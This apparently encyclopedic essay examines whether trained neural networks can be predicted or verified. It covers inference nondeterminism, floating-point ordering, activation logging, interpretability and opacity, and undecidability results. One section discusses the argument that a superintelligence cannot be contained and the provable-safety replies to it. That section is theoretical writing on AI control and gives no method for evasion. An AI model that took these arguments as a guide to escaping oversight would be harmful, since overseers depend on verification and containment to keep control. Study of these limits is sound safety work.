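# Whether a trained neural network can be verified well enough to predict what it will do

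## What it means to predict a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many repetitions of simple arithmetic. A computer, not a person, works out the settings that determine the results. It starts with arbitrary settings, compares the network's outputs with examples, and adjusts the settings until the outputs serve the purpose. In most uses the settings then stay the same, so the network is a fixed function running on a physical machine. It therefore seems that anyone with the settings and the input could predict what the network will do. How far that is true depends on what "predict" means, because the word covers several tasks of very different difficulty.

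### A network as a fixed function

Networks consist of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a table of numbers A, a list of numbers b and a function f. The layer takes an input list x and returns f(Ax + b), which becomes the input to the next layer. The entries of A and b are the weights, which training sets. Together with the architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers), they define what the network computes. Activations are the numbers that appear inside the network while it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

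A common choice for f is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear f, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, since a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

Bollig gives two tiny networks that have the same shape and differ only in their weights. Each takes two numbers, computes three activations with ReLUs, and combines them into one output. The weights of one are all 0, 1 or −1, and its output is

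ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is x₂ plus any amount by which x₁ exceeds it, which is the larger of the two inputs. The other network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is much harder to see what it computes. For some inputs its output is roughly the maximum, such as 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. But for −5 and −3, all three activations are zero, so the output is the last layer's constant, 0.07, while the maximum is −3.

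A language model is a far larger network, usually with an architecture called the transformer, whose layers also mix information between positions in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, and the input to each pass includes all the tokens picked so far.

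An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. When the model generates a command in an agreed format, such as to search the web, run code or send a message, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues generating from there. The network only produces tokens, but those tokens may depend on information that isn't in the weights, such as a web page retrieved in the previous step.

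### Determinism and predictability

In 1814, Laplace gave the classic statement that complete knowledge allows complete prediction. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and could analyse all that data. For it, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this intelligence, but that astronomy gave a faint idea of it. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut, for example, worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted that it would next pass near the sun in about April 1759.

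A trained network seems ideally suited to Laplace's kind of prediction, which works from complete knowledge of a system's state and laws. Its state is a finite list of numbers, the rules for computing its output are arithmetic, and its owner can copy both exactly. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its complete state and input are the same, as a forward pass does in exact arithmetic.

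A system is predictable if someone can say what it will do before it does it, with the resources they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes determinism and predictability as easy to confuse but, for finite beings at least, "simply not logically connected at all". A chaotic system can follow exact laws and still be hard to predict, because a tiny error in the starting measurement grows until the forecast is worthless. A language model that picks its tokens by a truly random draw is not deterministic, yet it will complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris" almost every time.

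The same entry has an example that fits agents fairly well. A woman sees a bright blue star at night and decides to stay outside. The state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would, because the starlight had not yet entered it. Likewise, a complete copy of an agent and its computer is not enough to determine what the agent will do next week if it will be reading other people's web pages in the meantime.

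The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguishes a prediction from a mere deduction by whether the result arrives before the event. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) points out that a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, however correct its equations were. By this test, running a second copy of a network ahead of the original can count as prediction if somebody already has the input.

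### Four tasks

The things people might want to establish about a network fall into four tasks, roughly in order of difficulty.

1. Reproduce one run. Given the weights, the input and everything else that affects the computation, obtain the same output again. For either of Bollig's tiny networks this takes at most nine multiplications and some additions.
2. Say what a run will do without performing it. Anyone who has seen that the tidy network computes a maximum can answer "93" for the inputs 4 and 93 at a glance. The untidy one offers no such rule to the eye.
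3. Prove something about every input in a set. The untidy network never gives an output below 0.07, whatever its inputs, because a ReLU never returns a negative number, the last layer multiplies the results by positive weights only, and it then adds 0.07. That covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of sample runs could do.
4. Prove something about the system at work in the world. Suppose a network picks the larger of two sensor readings to control a brake. Whether the car stops in time depends also on the sensors, the brake and the road.

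The order is only rough. A weak property that holds for every input, like the bound of 0.07, can take two lines to prove, while there may be no shortcut to the exact output of a single run. The halting problem also limits shortcuts for predicting what programs do, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

People often predict a thing's behaviour without looking inside it by treating it as if it had a goal. *Obstacles to mindreading* (benwr, 2026) gives the example of a slug on a rock. If you assume the slug is trying to get somewhere, you can predict where it will go and avoid putting your book there. This method can be applied to situations nobody has observed, but it is guesswork. A guess about goals that fits everything seen so far can fail in a new setting, much as "it computes the maximum" fails for the untidy network at −5 and −3.

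Formal verification replaces guesses with proofs. It means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, and the exact statement of the property and the inputs is the specification. Writing the specification can be the hard part. Nobody knows how to define in mathematics when a picture shows a dog, and, as Bollig remarks, anyone who could do so would probably not need a network. What people can write down are narrower properties. The most familiar is local robustness, which says that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. For an input x with m numbers in it, and a small allowance ε, the specification reads: for every x′ with

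|x₁ − x′₁| + … + |xₘ − x′ₘ| ≤ ε,

the class with the highest score is the same for x′ as for x.

Other examples in Bollig's notes concern fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in features such as gender get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network gives the same class as a large one on every input in some set, so it can safely replace the large one). A network can have any of these properties and still be wrong. For example, a classifier can be robust around a picture of a dog and classify every nearby picture as a cat. Verifiers often prove such properties by bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the layers instead of single inputs. The argument for 0.07 is a small example of this method.

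Once a network controls something, its specification must also cover time. Bollig's example is a requirement that a variable always fall back below a critical threshold soon after reaching it. To prove this, the verifier needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The proof applies to the real system only as far as that description is accurate.

Interpretability is the study of how a network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describes the aim of such work as a better understanding of models, algorithms and what they do. Researchers look inside networks for features, which are patterns of activation that represent recognisable concepts, and circuits, which are connected parts that carry out recognisable steps. If they found enough of these, they would have a short description of a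 large network that lets a person predict what it will do without running it, as the word "maximum" does for the tidy network.

### Opacity

People often call neural networks black boxes, which can mean that no one fully understands them or that no one can look inside them. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026), a part-time researcher, describes a speaker at a university event who told the audience that no one fully understands how modern AI systems work because they are black boxes. Henry agrees that no one fully understands them but says that it is possible to look inside. A customer who reaches a model over the internet sees only text going in and text coming out, but anyone with the weights can read the activations layer by layer. Henry compares the situation to that of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the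 1980s, and they still argue about what it does.

Philosophers usually discuss this as opacity, starting from Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". For a simulation, these are roughly the steps that someone would have to check to justify the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains that this impossibility is practical, resulting from limited time, money and computing power, and that a system can only be opaque to somebody in particular. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a stronger grade, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements no one can know.

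Large networks are certainly opaque in Humphreys's essential sense. If a network has 100 billion weights and uses each one once per token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years to check a single token. But a computer can repeat the calculation immediately and record every step, so the amount of arithmetic cannot be the only problem.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, makes this objection with a thought experiment. Susan, a super-scientist, knows and has checked every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know all the values one step earlier, without grasping which of those values was the reason. Checking what happened also doesn't enable her to say what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Susan lacks understanding, so Beisbart proposes that a method is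 opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This seems the better account for networks. Being able to say what would happen in a slightly different case is very close to being able to predict a run without performing it, and a full record of past runs does not supply that ability. In what follows, a system is opaque if someone can record its every step but people cannot explain its behaviour from the record.

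Networks are also harder to explain than simulations in one respect, because they have no equations that anyone chose for their meaning. Beisbart distinguishes three ways to explain why a climate simulation gives, say, a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres by 2100: through the computer's electronics, through its computations, or through the model climate and its equations. The first two explanations are too long for any person to know. Scientists can grasp the third because they chose the equations, though even they would struggle to say how the 0.44 would change under different assumptions about clouds. For a trained network, only the first two are available. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) locates the difficulty in the same place, noting that the training procedure is transparent enough for students to program in a first course but the resulting network is not transparent.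 *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are fully transparent as mathematics, but holds that the formula generally can't be intelligibly read as a description of its subject. Humphreys came to call this representational opacity, according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). Earlier work by Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado had raised the possibility that some of the representations inside such systems match no familiar concept and will never be knowable.

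Some philosophers argue that people can justifiably rely on a system whose workings are opaque to them. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that opacity can coexist with knowledge, at least for simulations. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce the outputs they do. One of his examples is AlphaFold 2, a network that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Where data exist for comparison, a high fraction of its predictions are very accurate. Given that record, Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction. An agent working among people has a less stable subject than AlphaFold does, because people can react to what it says about them and proteins cannot.

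### The main positions

Some researchers look to verification to predict what a network will do. A network follows a precise sequence of instructions, so it is possible in principle to prove how it will behave across a whole set of inputs, and only a proof covers the inputs nobody has tested. These researchers see the size of networks and writing specifications as the problems to solve.

Others think interpretability research can teach people to read a network well enough to know why it behaves as it does and predict what it will do in new situations, even if they never prove a theorem about it. They attribute the present ignorance to the field being young and expect more work to reduce it.

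A third camp expects neither approach to be enough for large systems that act in the open world. Its members think people should rely on a network only as far as its test results and track record justify, and use it only where an unforeseen failure would do limited harm.

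## What must be known to reproduce one action

Reproducing a single run is the easiest of the four tasks. For a small network on one computer, it takes only the weights and the input. Deployed language models run on machines that many customers share, usually pick their tokens at random, and often act on what their tools return. So if an agent sent a strange email, its operator would need to know more than the weights and the input to rerun the computation and get the same email.

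### The full list

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write the output y of a language model as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B).

Here x is the prompt and s is the sampling seed, the starting number from which the computer generates its "random" draws. M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, which includes the serving software, the type of chip and the way several chips share the work. T is a set of technical settings the operator fixes in advance. B is the state of the batch, the group of requests the machine processes together. For an agent, the formula must also include tool results, which become part of the next x, and the state of the outside world, which determines what the tools return and what the action does.

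| What fixes the action | Do operators usually have a record of it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions and earlier turns | Usually |
| Sampling seed | Sometimes |
| Order of arithmetic | Not directly, but it mostly follows from the software, the chips and the batch |
| Hardware | Yes, at least the type of chip |
| Other requests in the batch | Rarely |
| Tool results | Usually, since they are part of the text |
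| State of the outside world | Only what the tools returned |

Customers generally know much less than operators. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a provider can put new weights behind an old model name without telling anyone. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes to its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" results.

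Even the prompt can change without the tester noticing. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical prompts differed by a few characters. This alone made up to 37.6% of the answers differ between chips, which looked like a hardware problem.

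A replay can use logged tool results instead of calling the tools again. If an agent read a web page, the operator can feed the logged text back to the network even if the page has since changed. A replay reproduces only the tokens, so their effects may differ. For example, a command to delete a file has a different effect if the file is already gone.

### Why the order of addition matters

The order of arithmetic is on the list because computers round. They store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, has this example:

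(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing, and subtracting 1e20 again leaves zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. In exact arithmetic, both answers would be 0.1.

Language models commonly use a much coarser format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a format with twice as many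 bits, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers, though not for every set of numbers.

A forward pass contains a huge number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. The chips that run language models, called GPUs (graphics processing units), divide each sum into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. Different ways of dividing it give slightly different totals. (A verifier that reasons about exact arithmetic can miss these differences too.)

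A tiny difference in the scores usually has no visible effect, because the highest-scoring token is well ahead of the next one. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. Every later pass then starts from different text, and from there the two replies can differ completely.

### Other people's requests

Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers gave, that parallel processing itself causes the variation because a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added in that order.

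According to the company, the order of addition is usually fixed for a given batch size but changes with the size. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software then splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. The number of other people using the service at that moment therefore affects how the computer rounds a customer's numbers. The server is deterministic given the whole batch, which no customer sees.

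To measure the effect, the company prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". At least 72 of the 80 versions therefore came from the larger group, which split later.

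The company then rewrote the relevant GPU programs, known as kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is about 60% longer than the standard software took.

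Later work mostly supports this explanation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran many models on unmodified serving software and got identical bits whenever the software, chip type and batch size stayed the same. The content of the other requests never made a difference. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose kernels did add numbers in whatever order the cores finished. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found another exception on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. Repeated runs of one prompt gave different answers, even with no other requests in the batch, until they switched off the default attention kernel. In one case a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to put another token ahead.

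These differences can affect actions as well as wording. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required a tool, and in two cases the command it generated depended on the rest of the batch. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems. The differences affected only about 1% to 3% of these short tasks, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on those before it.

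### Different machines

Changing the hardware has a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

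The 9-point difference in accuracy on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Over 90% of its answers to those problems differed somewhere between set-ups, but most of the differences cancelled out in its overall score. Answer length still varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2,800 tokens. Models that answer without long working varied much less.

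When Yuan and colleagues used FP32 instead of BF16, only 2.2% of those answers differed, but FP32 doubles the memory needed and the running time. They also built a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept differences below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than FP32.

Two runs that sample with the same random seed can still pick different tokens if the draw falls close to the boundary between them, because their probabilities vary from run to run. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

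### Numerical chaos

These results raise the question of how small a disturbance can be and still matter. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this directly. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. They moved the embeddings x by a tiny distance ε in a direction v and measured how far the numbers at the last layer, f(x), moved in response:

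D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

For a smooth function in exact arithmetic, D settles down to a fixed slope as ε shrinks. In a real model they found three regimes:

- In the constant regime, the disturbance is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is identical to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the disturbance survives the first rounding and the early layers amplify it. The response depends on accidents of rounding and hardly at all on the direction of the disturbance.
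- In the signal-dominated regime, the disturbance is large enough to swamp the rounding errors, and the output changes in the way the network's mathematics implies.

The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-OSS-20B on 10 from each. As the embeddings moved in very small steps, the typical step changed nothing, but a few caused sudden jumps. The median slope was therefore zero, while the mean was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. The means are so large because each jump is divided by a tiny step. The jumps themselves were small, and the total movement at the last layer was between about 0.0001 and 0.015. On average, the top token's lead over the runner-up barely changed.

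To see when a jump could change the output, the researchers took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embeddings until the two highest-scoring tokens were almost tied. They then tested a grid of points around that position, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and recorded which token scored highest at each. Neighbouring points had different top tokens about 16% of the time, and the points sharing a top token formed roughly 800 separate patches. Higher precision made the chaotic regime start at smaller disturbances but didn't remove it.

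The experiment shows that when two tokens are close enough to a tie, nobody can tell which will win without doing the arithmetic in exactly the right order. The 16% figure is for neighbouring points around a tie that the researchers created by adjusting embeddings in ways no user can, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary answers are unstable. Users can only choose tokens, and replacing one token with another moves the embeddings much further than 10⁻¹⁰. Islam and colleagues also suggest that such numerical errors explain the 23% to 31% failure rates others have reported for groups of agents working together, but they didn't test any such groups.

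How much this matters in ordinary use depends on how often near-ties occur, which Cooper and colleagues measured over 2.6 million tokens of normal output. At about 1% of positions, the top two tokens were within 0.1 nats of each other, so the more probable one was at most about 10% more probable than the other. At about one position in 10,000, they were within 0.001 nats. For g below 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a gap smaller than g was roughly ρg, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model.

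In BF16, switching to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063 nats. A change of that size flips the choice only if the gap is smaller and the change is in the right direction, which is true half the time. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of a flip at any one token is about

½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3%.

Although each token has only a 0.3% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in a 500-token reply is 1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰, or nearly 80%, so most replies of that length will differ somewhere. In FP32 the typical change was several thousand times smaller, and the chance of a flip falls in proportion, but it reaches zero only if the arithmetic is exactly the same.

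### Getting the same bits again

Cooper and colleagues tried to make the arithmetic identical on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Their system, ReproFuse, uses only basic operations that follow a common standard on every chip, and it fixes the order of addition according to the size of the calculation. They compared it with ordinary BF16 and with LayerCast on 12 combinations of model and test. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems got a different answer on at least one type of GPU. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% did. With ReproFuse, no answers differed in 11 of the 12 combinations, and one problem differed in the other because of an attention kernel that they hadn't replaced. ReproFuse was also faster than LayerCast in every test.

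According to Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an outsider would need to know five things to reproduce the rounding of unmodified serving software: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work is split between chips, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it usually takes one extra whole number per pass. Random sampling also requires the seed. With this information, Cankaya's program predicted the results of several types of GPU while running on an ordinary processor. In one test it matched all 71 million numbers from an attention layer. The program doesn't yet work for chips other than NVIDIA's or for the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use.

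Operators who don't want to track batch sizes can use kernels whose results don't depend on them, and these kernels now slow serving much less than they used to. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that one customer asking for a reproducible answer could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in it had to use the slower kernels. By November, Xin and colleagues were serving two open models in 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes built into two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its large models, describes similar kernels and calls their overhead "minimal".

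The built-in modes don't always work, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, 2026) varied the batch, the way the server divided up a long prompt, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. Three of the four configurations they tested gave identical scores every time on a small Llama model, but all four failed some tests of each kind on a small Gemma model. They then wrote their own serving program, with a machine-checked proof that none of these choices affects the scores. The proof assumes that some of the surrounding software, such as the compiler, works correctly. It also shows only that the program is consistent, and they point out that a consistent program can still compute the wrong thing.

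Joshi and colleagues think exact reproducibility is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and they argue that looking at one fixed answer per prompt hides rare but dangerous ones. They would rather have a stable distribution of answers, or at least a stable meaning. This is a good argument against testing a model only at temperature zero, but a weak one against reproducibility, because an operator who records the seed can let the model give varied answers and still replay any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues are right, though, that the distribution matters more for predicting what a model will do, because one replay covers only one prompt and one draw.

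### Recording every step

An operator might also want a record of everything that happened inside the network. How large that would be follows from the model's dimensions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers. Each has a row of 14,336 units and 32 attention heads, which are the parts that move information between positions in the text. The units alone produce

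32 × 14,336 = 458,752 activations per token,

or about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ over 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

The attention heads produce far more values. For every token, each head calculates an attention weight for that token and for each one before it. For a text of n tokens, that is n(n + 1)/2 attention weights per head, or about 5 × 10⁹ for 100,000 tokens. With 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, the total is about 5 × 10¹².

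At two bytes per number, the unit activations take up about 92 gigabytes and the attention values about 10 terabytes, which together would fit on a single large hard drive. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the same calculation gives about 1.3 terabytes for the activations and about 160 terabytes for the attention values. The space needed for the attention values grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as much.

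Researchers already store activations on this scale. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a project to find features in two of Google's open models, stored about 17 pebibytes (19,000 terabytes) of them. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for similar research, can store them in compressed form. Other projects recompute them each time. *Llama Scope* (2024) explains that a token of text takes up 2 bytes but its activations at one point in the network take up about 8,000, and that reading so much data from disk had become the main bottleneck.

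Recording everything for every customer would take far more storage. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. Even if all of them went to the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the unit activations alone would fill about 1.8 million terabytes a day. Cankaya calls storing all activations infeasible and suggests keeping a hash (a short code calculated from the data) of one set of activations near the end of the run. Anyone who later repeats the run can check that the hash matches and then look at any activation.

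Fast attention kernels work through the text in blocks and never write out the full table of attention weights. To record the weights, an operator could switch to a kernel that does write out the table, but that kernel may add numbers in a different order, which could make the run slightly different.

All of this is possible, though it takes a lot of resources. Reading the record is harder. The operator investigating Tuesday's email would have 459,000 unlabelled numbers for every token, not counting attention, and would be in the same position as Beisbart's Susan. An exact replay at least lets them experiment. They can change one activation, run the model again and know that the change caused any difference in the email.

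## Whether prediction is possible in principle

An exact replay shows what a network does on one input that somebody already has. Predicting what it will do on untried inputs, or over a run of any length, requires a general method, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer some questions about computer programs. The theorems that some writers use to conclude that nobody can predict or control advanced AI are correct, but they apply to a real network only under assumptions that are easy to miss.

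### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a method that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such method exists, which makes the problem undecidable.

Suppose there were a program H that always got it right, so that H(P, x) is "halts" if program P halts on input x and "runs for ever" if it doesn't. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself. Now write a program D that takes the text of any program P and does two things:

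1. It computes H(P, P), which is H's verdict on what P does with its own text.
2. If the verdict is "halts", it goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs for ever", it stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H(D, D) is "halts" and stops if H(D, D) is "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than features such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, a method that could decide whether any given program ever prints "attack" would also solve the halting problem. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I with the output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints "attack" if and only if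 T halts on I, so deciding whether it prints "attack" also decides whether T halts. The proof for other properties has the same form.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R will harm people when it runs on data D. They then write a program that runs an arbitrary program T on input I and afterwards calls a procedure named HarmHumans. This program does harm exactly when T halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. They assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let such a machine run.

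The proof rules out a checker that accepts every program, always reaches a verdict and is never wrong. A checker can be useful without all three properties. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes fail to reach a verdict, and a cautious operator can then refuse to run the program, although this blocks some harmless programs too. Limiting the number of steps also makes the question decidable. Someone can find out whether a program will call HarmHumans within its first million steps on known data by running it in isolation for that many steps.

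A system that can simulate any program also need not be undecidable in every aspect of its behaviour. For example, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that has no instructions for writing to the disk will never erase a file, even if it can simulate any computation.

### Proofs about one program

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants engineers to build AI systems they can prove safe, replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can choose to write programs that come with a proof. Melo and colleagues made a similar case in 2025. They accept that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but point out that people can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from components already proved safe. They also want every such system to be guaranteed to halt.

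Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected this reply. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted. This is a reasonable doubt about what engineers will achieve, but it no longer depends on the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify these programs. At the time of their paper, the best known one with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run for ever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof of whether each five-state program stops, and confirmed the record holder.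 Its members succeeded without a general method because they could use different arguments for different programs.

A single program can still behave in a way that nobody can prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms will never halt if they are consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can then use the axioms to prove that it never halts. No known theorem shows that any particular trained network is such a program. But today's networks were trained to perform well, and nobody designed them to make their behavior provable, so Omohundro's reply gives no assurance about them.

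### A network as a finite machine

The halting theorem also depends on unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with N possible states and no outside input must either stop within N steps or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. Anyone could find out which by running it for N steps.

A network with fixed precision and a fixed context window (the longest text it can take in) is a finite machine of this kind. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so in principle someone could run the network on all of them and answer any question about its outputs from the resulting list. But Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a window of about 131,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^670,000 different full-length texts. There are about 10^51 prompts of just ten tokens, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^25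 years to get through them.

Verifiers do not always need to work through such a list. Bollig proves that questions about a ReLU network are decidable even if its inputs are exact real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. Each ReLU unit can be written as a logical statement that either its incoming sum z is at most 0 and its output is 0, or z is positive and its output is z. Together, these statements describe the whole network using only addition, comparison and logical words, and there is a method for deciding whether any statement in that language is true. Common kinds of question are NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time on the worst cases. Some other networks use smooth functions involving exponentials, such as the sigmoid and tanh. For a set of functions that includes these two, the general question is equivalent to a problem of Alfred Tarski's about arithmetic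 with exponentials, which Bollig lists as unsolved.

An agent that can save files is harder to treat as a finite machine. Turing's theoretical computer has a finite set of rules and an endless tape on which it reads and writes symbols. A fixed network can supply the rules. At each step, it reads the current symbol and a note of the current state, and outputs a command to write a new symbol and move along the tape. An ordinary tool carries out the command in a file. If the file can grow without limit, the network and its tool together can run any program, and the halting theorem applies to such agents as a class.

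Even without tools, a network can use its own output as a scratchpad. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. The proof applies to an idealised model that can handle text of any length and multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of that length.

Real disks are finite, so the agent is still a finite machine. But a one-terabyte disk can be in 2^(8,000,000,000,000) different states, so waiting for the agent to repeat a state is impractical. If the agent also reads the web, the argument about repeating cycles fails.

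### What is decidable for transformers

Logicians have worked out fairly exactly which assumptions make questions about transformers undecidable. They usually study a transformer that accepts or rejects a text, and ask whether it accepts at least one text. Many safety guarantees depend on answering this kind of question. For example, to prove that a network never approves a payment without a signature, a bank must show that the network approves no text that lacks one.

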